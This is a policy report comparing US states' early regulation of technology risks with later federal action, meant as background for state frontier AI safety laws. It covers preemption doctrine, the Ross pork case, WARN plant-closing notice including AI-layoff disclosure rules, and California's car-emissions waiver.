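# When US states regulate a technology risk before Congress does: past cases and frontier AI safety rules

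## How state and federal law interact, and how the cases are compared

Both the states and Congress can regulate most kinds of business, and on many new risks the states have acted first. Congress may then pass a similar national law, pass a weaker one that overrides the state laws, or do nothing. Congress took 17 years to follow Maine in requiring notice of plant closings, but it acted much sooner on spam, plastic microbeads and labels for genetically modified (GM) food.

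California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, before Congress has passed any. In *Technology Federalism*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Kohler (2025) describes the states as "regulators of first resort" on technologies where Congress has been slow to legislate. How long the states' rules survive depends partly on politics and partly on the law that resolves conflicts between state and federal rules.

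### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, whatever their own state's laws provide. Courts have built on that clause the doctrine of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt in express words, or courts can infer preemption from a statute's structure and purpose. Schweitzer (2011), in *The Law of Preemption*, a handbook for state attorneys general, gives plain examples of the three main kinds:

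- Express preemption: Congress writes the displacement into the statute. A federal law of 1994 bars states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking companies.
- Field preemption: federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves the states no room. Nuclear safety is such a field.
- Conflict preemption: a firm cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs a federal purpose. Federal law requires time-and-a-half pay for most employees' overtime, so a state law ordering ordinary pay would fall.

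The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. California barred new nuclear plants until a state agency found that there was an adequate way to dispose of spent fuel. Utilities argued that only the federal government could regulate anything nuclear, but the Supreme Court let the law stand in 1983 because California's reasons were economic. The same law would have intruded on the federal field if California's reason had been safety. The limits of obstruction are even less clear. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice among safety devices. The Court blocked a state-law suit over a missing air bag because a duty to install one would have removed that choice.

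Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state laws on matters such as health and safety. But the Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) finds that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. In 2016 the Court appeared to stop applying it to statutes that expressly preempt state law. State legislators therefore cannot be sure how much state law a new federal statute will displace until a court rules.

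### Floors, ceilings and exceptions

Congress also decides how much room to leave. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, and a federal ceiling is a rule that they may not. Mermin (2009), in *Preemption*, a guide for public-health workers, takes the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor: states may set stricter water standards than the federal ones. Federal pesticide law, by contrast, puts a ceiling on labels. A state that wanted the word "poison" in red letters could not demand it unless the federal rule did too. (Such a ceiling usually rules out weaker state requirements as well, so the name is a little misleading.)

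The exact wording of a federal statute can determine which state rules it blocks. Some statutes forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. California rules for slaughterhouses failed in 2012 because of that phrase, even though the slaughterhouses could have complied with both sets of rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that state rules that mirror the federal ones can survive this kind of clause, and that states can generally let injured people sue for damages under those rules. Firms may therefore face additional liability under state law even when the state cannot impose additional requirements.

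Businesses tend to prefer ceilings, while public-health advocates tend to prefer floors. Mermin points out, though, that a firm that has already paid to adapt to varied state laws may see no reason to make compliance easier for its competitors. One explanation for why Congress acts is defensive preemption, in which an industry seeks a federal ceiling to escape multiplying or stricter state rules. The industry usually argues that a national company should not have to follow a "patchwork" of fifty different laws. Mermin replies that lobbyists often make this argument when only one or two state laws exist. He was writing for people who wanted stricter rules, but anyone can check his claim by counting the state laws in force when an industry first asked for a ceiling.

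One way to limit preemption is a savings clause, which preserves specified kinds of state law. Some savings clauses disclaim preemption outright, others provide that obeying federal law does not excuse a firm from liability under state law, and others preserve existing legal remedies. A savings clause does not guarantee that a state-law claim will survive. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had one for common-law liability, the judge-made law behind most injury suits. The Court accepted that this clause took the air-bag suit outside the statute's express preemption, but still blocked the suit as an obstacle to federal policy.

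A waiver is federal permission for a state to enforce a rule of its own that federal law would otherwise preempt. California's waiver for car emissions is the leading example.

A moratorium bans state regulation for a set period, with or without a federal rule in its place. Without a federal rule, firms face no specific rule from either government during that period, so the moratorium is not usefully described as a floor or a ceiling. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters must win a majority again to keep the law, which supporters of an ordinary statute don't have to do. If a federal ceiling has a sunset clause, the states regain power when Congress does not renew it.

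### Why one large state can bind a national industry

A state can regulate only what happens or is sold within its borders, but its rules often affect other states. Suppose a state with a big share of the national market adopts a strict product standard. A manufacturer can build everything to that standard, run a separate line for that state, or stop selling there. If separate production costs more than complying everywhere, and the market is too valuable to abandon, the manufacturer will build everything to the strict standard, including what it sells in other states. Kohler refers to this by its common name, the "California Effect", and finds it in fields from the environment to consumer protection. The effect should be weaker where the state is small or the product is easy to vary by location. It should be strongest for duties that apply to a whole company, such as publishing a plan, since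 a firm cannot easily publish something in only one state.

The Constitution limits this power even where Congress has passed no law. It gives Congress authority over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly restrict such commerce on their own. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause, and the leading recent case on it concerns a state law on pork sales.

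In November 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of whole pork from pigs kept without room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, wherever the farm is. California imports most of its pork, so farmers elsewhere stood to bear most of the cost. Two farm groups sued. They conceded that the measure burdened Californian and outside producers equally, but argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls commerce in other states. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The majority observed that many, perhaps most, state laws affect behavior elsewhere.

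The producers also relied on an older test, under which a court strikes down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The Court split on this argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought the balancing test was workable. The Court still upheld Proposition 12 by one vote, because Justice Barrett, who agreed there was a burden, did not believe judges could weigh it against a moral interest in how animals live.

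Much of the disagreement was about whether manufacturers really have the choice described above. Justice Gorsuch wrote that pork producers could adapt, segregate their supply or leave California. Justice Kavanaugh thought that California's market share left them little choice but to comply. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause Protections Against Regulation of Business* (2023) likewise stresses how hard it is to separate the pork bound for one large state. Gorsuch's side prevailed, so a large state has considerable freedom to set terms for its own market as long as it does not favor local firms. *Ross* did not settle what happens when two states impose contradictory requirements.

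An industry that opposes an even-handed state law now has a better chance of blocking it through Congress than through this doctrine. Congress could set a national rule for pig farming, and after the ruling some members reintroduced a bill to stop states from imposing stricter requirements on farmers in other states.

### States as laboratories, and a doubt

The best-known argument for letting states act first comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), in which the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's requirement for a license to manufacture ice for sale. Brandeis wrote that it was a happy feature of the federal system that a "single courageous State" could, if its people wished, "serve as a laboratory" and test new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

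People now quote the passage mostly to oppose federal interference, but Golden and Levinson point out in *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law* (2024) that Brandeis was complaining about judges. Writing during the Depression, he wanted both "the States and the Nation" to have room to experiment, and he might well have welcomed a national rule that drew on what one state had learned. Golden and Levinson also doubt his claim that a state can experiment without risk to the rest of the country. When Colorado legalized marijuana sales, residents of neighboring states could drive over and buy it, and Nebraska and Oklahoma tried to sue. The California Effect is a similar kind of spillover.

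The more serious doubt is whether states experiment and learn at all, or simply copy each other or wait. Golden and Levinson draw on the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman, who argued in 1980 that federalism would produce few useful experiments. Politicians who want re-election have reason to avoid risky new policies, and a state that waits can copy a neighbor's successful policy without taking the risk itself. Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy added in 2009 that this free-riding should be worst for policies that are easy to notice, easy to copy and about equally useful everywhere, and they thought such policies were good candidates for national action. A law that makes companies disclose something fits that description fairly well. Many state bills also come from national advocacy groups that will work in any legislature where they have influence.

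Competition between states can spread a policy or slow its adoption. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives the example of lotteries, which spread partly because states feared losing revenue when residents crossed the border to buy tickets. Competition can also discourage labor and environmental rules if lawmakers expect businesses to leave.

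Policies from the 1950s to the 1990s tended to spread between states that were close together or had similar populations, according to a summary in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics. Since the 2000s, the best predictor of whether a state adopts a policy has been whether politically aligned states already have. The underlying study, *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2022), finds that party control matters even after allowing for voters' own preferences. Legislators may still be learning from other states, but mainly from those run by their own party. If twenty states have nearly identical statutes, however, nineteen may simply have copied the first. The number of states with a law is therefore better evidence of pressure on Congress than of whether the law works.

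### Three outcomes and eight cases

The comparison rests on three outcomes: interval, stringency and lock-in.

The interval is the number of years from the enactment of the first binding state law on a risk to the enactment of the first binding federal statute on the same risk. Executive orders, agency guidance and voluntary pledges by companies do not end the interval. A moratorium that restrains the states but places no requirements on firms does not end it either, and the same is true of a federal statute for one sector when the risk runs across the whole economy. Where Congress has not yet acted, the interval is open and only its minimum length is known. The comparison includes these cases because omitting them would make Congress look faster than it is.

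A rule's stringency depends on whom it covers, what it requires of them, and the penalties for a breach. This report compares each federal rule with the existing state laws on each of these points. A single score would hide too much, because a federal statute can cover more firms than any state law while requiring less of each. The effect of a federal statute also depends on whether it is a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. A modest floor raises protection in states that had no law and leaves stricter state laws in place, whereas a ceiling with the same requirements reduces protection in the stricter states.

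Lock-in is the persistence of an early rule or design choice because changing it has become expensive or politically hard. To identify it, this report traces early choices, such as a definition, a size threshold or who may enforce the law, through later state laws, the federal statute and any amendments. A rule may also last because people are content with it, so survival alone is weak evidence of lock-in. Failed attempts to change the rule and money firms have already spent on compliance are stronger evidence. Lock-in takes more judgment to assess than the other two outcomes.

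This report compares frontier AI with seven past cases: plant-closing notice, car emissions, data breach notification, consumer privacy, spam, microbeads and GM food labels. In each case, a state acted first and the affected firms operated across state lines. Plant closing is an economic risk that has little to do with any particular technology, but the report includes it because its remedy, compulsory disclosure by firms, resembles the first AI safety laws. The report includes data breach notification and consumer privacy, where state laws piled up while federal bills stalled, to avoid the bias of studying only risks on which Congress eventually legislated.

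These cases were hand-picked, and all of them were prominent enough to leave a record. The set leaves out state laws that drew no federal attention, so it can't be used to estimate how likely Congress is to respond at all. Spam, microbeads and GM labels were included because Congress moved fast on them, so their share of the cases doesn't show how often Congress does so.

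## Plant-closing notice: from Maine in 1971 to the federal act of 1988

A plant-closing law requires an employer to warn its workers, and usually the local authorities, some weeks before it shuts a site or lays off a large part of its staff. The warning gives workers time to look for other jobs while they still have wages, and officials time to arrange retraining or help find a buyer. Maine passed such a law in 1971, and Congress passed a national one, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN), in 1988.

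### Three states with binding laws

Maine called its 1971 statute An Act Providing Notice or Severance Pay by Employers, which suggests that a departing employer could pay its workers instead of warning them. The Maine State Legislature's *Maine's "Plant Closing" Law*, which lists every change to the law, shows amendments in 1973 and 1975 and then a 1981 act on notifying employees when a plant leaves the state. The interval between Maine's law and the federal act is therefore a little uncertain. It is 17 years counting from 1971, but could be as short as seven if only an outright duty to give notice counts. The 1971 date seems better because that law already put an obligation on employers who closed a plant.

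By early 1988 only Wisconsin and Hawaii had joined Maine in requiring notice of plant closings, according to *Why WARN?*, a 1990 article by the labor economists Ehrenberg and Jakubson. Massachusetts, Maryland and Michigan had voluntary programs that urged firms to give notice or to continue benefits. Connecticut required no notice, but it made firms that were not bankrupt maintain health insurance and other benefits for up to 120 days for workers who lost their jobs in a shutdown. South Carolina required two weeks' notice, but only from employers who required workers to give notice before quitting.

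Maine and Wisconsin set low penalties for employers who failed to give notice. Maine's was $500 per establishment and Wisconsin's was $50 per employee, so closing a 100-worker plant without notice could cost an employer $500 in Maine and $5,000 in Wisconsin. Hawaii's penalty was much larger, at three months' wages and benefits for each worker laid off.

Severance pay was the expensive part of Maine's law. By the mid-1980s, an employer with 100 or more people at a site owed each worker a week's pay for each year of service if it closed the site or moved it at least 100 miles away. This requirement excluded workers who had less than three years' service, took a job at the new location, or had a contract that already dealt with severance. It also exempted closings forced by a physical calamity.

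### The Supreme Court upholds Maine's severance pay

In May 1981 the Fort Halifax Packing Company closed its poultry plant in Winslow, Maine, and laid off almost all of its about 100 workers. Nineteen of them had worked there for more than twenty years. Eleven employees sued for severance pay, and the state's director of labor standards then brought a suit that replaced theirs. The claims of 93 workers came to about $256,600, roughly five hundred times the penalty for failing to give notice.

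The company argued that federal law had already displaced Maine's. It relied mainly on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which regulates pensions and other workplace benefits, including severance pay, and overrides state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan". The US Chamber of Commerce agreed with the company, as did the Reagan administration in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Reversal*.

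The company lost five to four in *Fort Halifax Packing Co., Inc. v. Coyne* (1987), in which the U.S. Supreme Court's majority distinguished a benefit from a plan. The majority reasoned that Congress had preempted state laws about plans because a plan needs continuing administration, such as deciding who is eligible, keeping records and making regular payments, and a "patchwork" of state rules would make that work costly. Maine's law required a single payment after a single event that might never happen. Complying took "little more than" writing a check, so there was no continuing administration for uniform federal rules to protect. The majority agreed with an earlier ruling against a Hawaii law that required employers to provide a comprehensive health plan, because such a plan does need continuing administration.

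The four dissenters feared that a state could now impose all sorts of benefits by calling them non-administrative. Justice Brennan replied for the majority that ERISA would still preempt the state law if a benefit needed an ongoing program in practice, whatever the state called it.

Fort Halifax also argued that Maine's law interfered with collective bargaining under the National Labor Relations Act, because it gave workers something their union would otherwise have had to bargain for. The Court answered that every state law on working conditions gives workers something without bargaining. The federal act protects the process of bargaining and leaves states free to set minimum terms.

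After June 1987, employers could no longer expect ERISA or the labor act to override state severance laws like Maine's. Employers who wanted to end those laws would have needed a new federal statute. Congress passed a statute on plant closings fourteen months later, but it left the state laws in place.

### From 180 days to 60

Serious debate about a national notice law began in the recession of the mid-1970s, and the closing of large steel mills in places such as Youngstown, Ohio, kept it going. Congress considered a bill every year from 1979. Early versions would have required employers to give up to 180 days' notice, depending on how many jobs were at risk, and to consult workers' representatives and local officials about ways to avoid the losses. The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' *Plant Closings, Workers' Rights, and the WARN Act's 20th Anniversary* (2009),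 the record of a hearing held in 2008, credits Senator Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio with much of the work toward a national law.

Supporters had an economic argument as well as a humane one. An employer who closes a plant does not pay the full cost. Its unemployment insurance taxes rise by less than the benefits its former workers draw, and the town loses tax revenue just as more people need its services. Supporters could also point to Canada and most European countries, which already required notice.

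Opponents replied that a firm known to be closing would lose its customers, its credit and its best workers, and might lose any chance of being sold. They also expected firms to hire fewer people if layoffs became more expensive. Many objected more to making notice compulsory than to notice itself.

Metzenbaum and his allies made substantial concessions, including cutting the notice period to 60 days, and attached the measure to the major trade bill of 1988. President Reagan vetoed the trade bill because of the plant-closing provisions. Metzenbaum then introduced them as a separate bill, which the Senate approved on July 6 and the House a week later. It became law on August 4 without Reagan's signature. Ehrenberg and Jakubson write that Reagan still opposed the measure on principle but gave way to election-year political pressure.

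### What WARN requires

WARN applies to employers with at least 100 workers, not counting part-timers. They must give 60 days' written notice before a mass layoff or before closing a site where 50 or more people will lose their jobs. A mass layoff is one that cuts at least 500 jobs at a site, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the workforce there. The notice goes to the workers or their union, to a state office for displaced workers and to local government.

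The notice requirement has many exceptions. A firm may give less notice if it is looking for a buyer or new capital that might save the plant, if business conditions change in a way it could not reasonably foresee, or if a natural disaster causes the closing. It need not give any notice when it hired people for a particular project and the project ends, or when it moves a short distance and offers everyone a job at the new site. The firm must prove that an exception applies.

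An employer who breaks the law owes each worker back pay and benefits for each day of missing notice, up to 60 days, plus $500 a day for failing to tell the local government. That is far more than Maine or Wisconsin charged for a missed notice, though less than Hawaii's three months. The Department of Labor enforces the minimum wage, but no federal agency enforces WARN, so workers, unions or local governments have to sue in federal court.

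WARN is also a floor. States can ask for longer notice or cover smaller firms, and Maine kept its severance pay.

### Why a patchwork does not explain the act

Three states had binding notice laws when Congress acted, and in two of them the penalty for a violation was only a minor fine. Conflicting state rules were not a serious problem for any national company. Business groups lobbied against the federal bill, and the act that passed still left employers subject to state law. The act is therefore a poor example of defensive preemption. Employers did make a version of the patchwork argument in *Fort Halifax*, but they used it to ask judges to strike down a state rule, not to ask Congress for a national one.

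It is unclear how much Congress learned from the states. Maine's severance rule and WARN both start at 100 employees, but this is weak evidence of copying because many European laws had the same cutoff. Congress did not adopt severance pay, the only part of Maine's law that had cost employers a significant amount of money.

Visible job losses, a long union campaign and a well-timed vote better explain why the federal act passed. The job losses and the campaign don't fully explain it, because the bills had failed every year since 1979. By 1988 the sponsors had cut the longest notice period by two-thirds, and a presidential election was three months away when the bill became law. Either change might have been enough, and one case can't show which mattered. The three state laws may have made the idea seem less radical, but there is little sign that they forced anyone to act.

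### Whether workers got notice, and whether it helped

The first federal surveys on advance notice did not separate workers who had received a formal letter from those who had only guessed from weak orders that a layoff was coming. In three surveys of people who had lost long-held jobs between 1979 and 1987, more than half said that they had received notice or had expected the layoff. Opponents could argue that decent employers already warned their workers, and these results seemed to support them.

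The January 1988 survey had a separate question about written notice. Only 20% of the workers had received any, and 7% had received it at least two months ahead. WARN therefore required something that few employers were doing by choice.

It is less clear how much notice helps workers. Studies using the two earlier surveys found that people with notice were more likely to avoid unemployment, because some found a new job before the old one ended. But notice did not change how long unemployment lasted for those who became unemployed, and it mostly had no effect on later earnings. A study using the 1988 question found a smaller benefit from formal written notice. Ehrenberg and Jakubson reasonably conclude that a letter helps only when workers have not already guessed the news.

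There is less research on whole communities. One study examined closings in Maine before the state had its law. Where a firm had voluntarily given at least a month's notice, local unemployment rose less in the month of the closing. The local labor force also shrank more, so some of the workers may have moved away or stopped looking for work. All of the American studies dealt with notice given before WARN, much of it voluntary. Notice might only help workers who receive it fill a fixed number of vacancies before those who don't. In that case, a national law would spread the advantage more widely without creating jobs.

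Researchers also found little of the predicted harm. Firms that gave notice did not lose their most productive workers early, and a study of 32 closings in the 1950s and 1960s found that output rarely suffered. Researchers had hardly tested the other fears, about credit, customers and hiring.

WARN reached few people. In New York in 1989, employers filed 127 notices covering 22,822 workers, or 4.6% of the people who started unemployment benefits in the state over roughly the same months. The act didn't cover most layoffs because either the layoff or the employer was too small.

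The evidence on compliance conflicts. Ehrenberg and Jakubson thought compliance was high, partly because officials knew of only eight to ten lawsuits nationwide by early 1990. In Pennsylvania, about 30% of the notices came from employers who did not have to send one. Later reviews by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, found much lower compliance, according to a summary that Richard Trumka of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, gave the Senate committee in 2008. In 1993 GAO found that only about half of the employers who owed notice had given it. Its 2003 review found that WARN covered about a quarter of the closures and mass layoffs in 2001, and that employers gave notice in about a third of those. If both of the 2003 review's figures are right, roughly one large closure or layoff in twelve came with a notice that the law required.

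Trumka wanted a stronger law and so had reason to stress the failures, but GAO's reviews are better evidence than a count of lawsuits, because a low count can mean either that employers comply or that laid-off workers don't sue. Workers who did sue often lost. The *Toledo Blade*, an Ohio newspaper, examined 226 WARN cases filed since 1989 and found that judges had thrown out 118. In one Ohio case that ended in a settlement, each worker received $375.

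Several bills since then would have extended the notice period to 90 days and covered smaller layoffs. The House approved one in 2007, but WARN's thresholds have not changed since 1988.

### Stricter state laws, and a question about AI

States have done more of the revising. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2025) counted fifteen states with their own notice acts by the end of 2025, including Ohio and Washington, which joined the list that year. The total depends on which laws are counted. The Sugar Law Center, a workers' rights group in Detroit, adds Massachusetts and describes Tennessee's law as little more than a duty to telephone a state official. It lists Michigan's scheme as still voluntary and without "meaningful effect".

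Many of these laws are stricter than WARN, as the National Law Review's *The State of Employment Law* (2025) shows. Illinois covers employers with at least 75 full-time workers and layoffs of 25 or more. New Jersey requires 90 days' notice and, much like Maine, severance pay of a week's wages for each year worked. In 1988 Maryland only urged firms to give notice, but it now requires notice from employers with at least 50 workers when as few as 15 lose their jobs. Maine moved partly the other way in 2016, when an act brought its rules on closings and mass layoffs into line with federal law but strengthened severance pay.

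The newest additions to state notice rules concern AI. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that New York would ask about automation in its layoff notices, which employers must send 90 days ahead. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* reported that no state had used its notice law this way before. Since March 2025 the form has had a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and an employer who ticks it must name the technology. The lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025) call the question mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) questions whether employers see it that way, because the legislature never changed the statute and the state has not defined the terms.

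More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none blamed AI or automation. Nationally, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, about a fifth of all the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The two counts cover different employers and periods, so some gap is natural, but one this wide suggests that companies are more willing to mention AI to investors and reporters than to tick a box on a government form. An employment lawyer told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

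Connecticut and California have since put the duty into statute. Connecticut has no general notice law, so it attached the duty to the federal notice. From October 1, 2026, employers who send the state a WARN notice must also state whether the layoffs relate to their use of AI or other technological change, according to the law firm Paul Hastings.

California's law, signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect in July 2027. When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must list the job functions it will automate. The state will publish quarterly totals. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that a union federation sponsored the bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

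The legislature narrowed the California bill before passing it, much as Congress had narrowed WARN. The first version in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) would have required 90 days' notice for as few as 25 workers and given displaced workers a right to bid first for other jobs at larger firms. A later draft would have made companies report when they stopped hiring because of AI. The final law includes none of these provisions. It leaves California's existing thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

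For AI layoffs, the interval starts with Connecticut's 2026 act, because New York's checkbox is on an agency form rather than in a statute. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and the department would publish the results. It was still pending in early December 2026.

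## Car emissions: California's rules, the federal standards and the waiver

Unlike employers, who fought the federal plant-closing law to the end, carmakers eventually asked Congress for a national law, because California had begun to limit tailpipe emissions and other states seemed ready to set their own limits. Congress ordered national standards in 1965 and overrode state standards in 1967. It let only California keep setting its own, subject to federal permission, and courts are still hearing disputes over that permission.

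### Los Angeles smog and California's first rules

Los Angeles had its first severe smog in July 1943. The mountains around the city and a layer of warm air above it trap pollution close to the ground. Residents at first blamed factories and refineries. Around 1950 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, found that much of the smog formed in the air. Hydrocarbons, which come largely from unburned fuel, react in sunlight with nitrogen oxides to make ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs and damages crops. Cars emitted large amounts of both hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, as well as carbon monoxide, which is poisonous on its own. Local officials could order refineries to cut their emissions, but they had no authority over how carmakers built engines.

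In 1959 California's legislature told the state's Department of Public Health to set emission standards for motor vehicles. The department chose exhaust limits of 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5% carbon monoxide. The limits had no immediate effect, because no carmaker was selling equipment that could meet them. A 1960 act provided for enforcement by creating a Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board to test control devices and certify those that worked. About a year after the board certified two devices for the same purpose, new cars sold in California had to carry one.

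The first controls dealt with gas that leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, the housing around the engine's crankshaft. Cars of the time vented this gas into the open air, and it accounted for perhaps a quarter of their hydrocarbon emissions. A cheap valve and hose could send it back into the engine to burn. Carmakers put this device on cars for California from the 1961 models and on cars nationwide from 1963, before any federal law required it.

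Early in 1964 the manufacturers said they could not meet California's exhaust limits before the 1967 models. In June the board certified four exhaust devices, all from outside companies, which made controls compulsory on the 1966 models. The manufacturers now faced having to buy catalytic mufflers and afterburners from other firms and fit them to their cars. Within about two months they announced that they could meet the limits in 1966 by adjusting their engines or pumping air into the exhaust to burn the leftover fuel. According to the consultancy MJB&A (2018), no other jurisdiction in the world had yet set tailpipe standards for new vehicles.

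It is usually hard to show that a regulation produced a technology, because that depends on what firms would have done without the regulation. The think tank Equitable Growth (2016) raises this difficulty in a case study of cars and pollution rules. The timing makes the evidence from California stronger than most, because the carmakers had named a date for introducing the technology and brought it forward by a year once competitors had a product to sell. The Justice Department later accused the carmakers of colluding to hold back pollution controls, and they settled in 1969 without admitting it. The 1960 act gave outside firms a reason to find out what was technically possible, so the board did not need to know what Detroit's engineers could achieve.

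### Carmakers change their position

Carmakers had opposed California's rules. Once the rules were in place, they argued that California was a special case, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment article on past technologies. This was partly true, given the geography of Los Angeles, and it suited the carmakers because it implied that neither Congress nor any other state needed to act. After New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own emission rules, the industry called for national standards.

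This was the beginning of defensive preemption. Only California had exhaust limits at the time, so the carmakers were reacting to laws they expected other states to pass. Their worry was reasonable because they design engines years ahead, and a second state with different limits, or just a different test, could have forced them to build another version.

The Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act of October 1965 required the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to set emission standards for new vehicles, taking account of technical feasibility and cost. The department issued its first standards on March 30, 1966, for the 1968 models. They closely followed California's, with the same main limits of 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5% carbon monoxide, and inspectors used California's test procedure to measure emissions. The standards also set looser limits for small engines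 and banned crankcase emissions.

Congress passed the 1965 act six years after California's 1959 mandate and five years after the state's 1960 act, which was the first to put a duty on anyone selling cars. Exhaust limits took effect in the rest of the country two model years later than in California.

### The 1967 compromise

The 1965 act did not override state standards, so carmakers had a federal rule to meet and still risked facing many state ones. They went back to Congress to ask it to stop states from setting stricter standards. A federal appeals court later wrote that they feared "having to meet fifty-one separate sets of emissions control requirements". California's members of Congress wanted to protect their state's program, which was ahead of the federal one.

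The Senate's bill preempted state standards but required the secretary to waive the preemption for California unless he made certain findings. A House committee, following an amendment from John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, changed this to let the secretary choose whether to allow California stricter standards. This would have protected California much less, because carmakers would only have had to persuade one official to do nothing. California's delegation fought the change on the House floor and restored the Senate's approach.

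The resulting statute, the Air Quality Act of 1967, barred states from enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". It offered the waiver to any state that had adopted emission standards, other than crankcase standards, before March 30, 1966, the day the first federal limits came out. Only California qualified, though the statute did not name it. The National Academies attribute the exemption to California's air, which was worse than the rest of the country's, and to the state's long history of setting its own standards.

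Congress had thus barred 49 states from setting limits stricter than the federal ones. California could set its own limits, but only if they were stricter. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry learned it could live with two standards, California's and the federal one, but not with more. That seems right about the bargain, though carmakers had asked for one standard and accepted two only because they lost the vote.

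### How the waiver works

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over waiver decisions when it was created in 1970. Under the present text of the Clean Air Act, a waiver goes through these steps:

1. California adopts its standards through its own rulemaking.
2. The state determines that its standards, "in the aggregate", will protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones.
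3. California asks the EPA for a waiver, and the EPA gives the public notice and an opportunity for a hearing.
4. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds one of three grounds for refusal:
   - California's determination was arbitrary and capricious.
   - The state does not need its standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
   - The standards are inconsistent with section 202(a) of the act. In practice, this ground mostly concerns whether manufacturers have enough time to develop and fit the technology, considering its cost.

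The EPA may not refuse a waiver because it thinks California's policy is unwise. Anyone who opposes a waiver has to prove that a ground for refusal exists. The State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in one of the current lawsuits, quotes a 1979 decision in which an appeals court called the EPA's role "modest in scope". California is arguing its own side, but the record supports it on this point. The EPA has granted more than 75 waivers, under presidents of both parties.

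Congress added the words "in the aggregate" in 1977. Until then, each California standard had to be stricter than its federal counterpart, but controlling one pollutant can make it harder to control another. California wanted tight limits on nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and the change let it accept a looser limit on carbon monoxide to get them.

In 1977, Congress also allowed other states to adopt California's vehicle standards in place of the federal ones. A state can do so if its air fails federal health standards, it copies California's standards exactly, and it gives manufacturers at least two years' notice. According to *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress* (Mindock, 2026), seventeen states have adopted California standards. California's market was already large enough to influence what carmakers built, and this provision let its standards apply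 in other states' markets too.

In 1990 Congress created a similar system for off-road engines, such as those in lawnmowers, bulldozers and ships, but reserved two categories of them entirely for federal regulation.

### The 90% cuts, and a California limit that became federal

The 1965 act had told officials to weigh feasibility and cost, but in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, Congress wrote the size of the emission cuts into the statute. Carmakers had to reduce hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90% from 1971 levels by the 1976 models. No manufacturer yet knew how to make these cuts in a mass-produced car.

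The EPA converted the percentages into limits in grams per mile. The first standards had limited the concentration of pollutants in the exhaust, which allowed a large engine to pollute more than a small one because it puts out more exhaust.

The EPA postponed the 1975 limits for a year and set interim ones. These were stricter in California, at 0.9 grams of hydrocarbons and 9 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, compared with 1.5 and 15 elsewhere. One aim was to let manufacturers introduce catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust chemically, in California first. Further delays followed, and in 1977 Congress put off the full limits to 1980 and 1981 and relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

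In 1989 California went further than the weakened federal standard by adopting a new hydrocarbon limit of 0.25 grams per mile (not counting methane), to go with a nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4. Congress wrote the same figures into the Clean Air Act in 1990. Henry Waxman, a California congressman who helped draft the law, wrote in a 1991 article that the federal standards were "based on standards adopted in 1989 by the state of California".

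| Rule | First model year | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's first exhaust limits | 1966 | 275 parts per million | 1.5% | no limit |
| First federal limits | 1968 | 275 parts per million | 1.5% | no limit |
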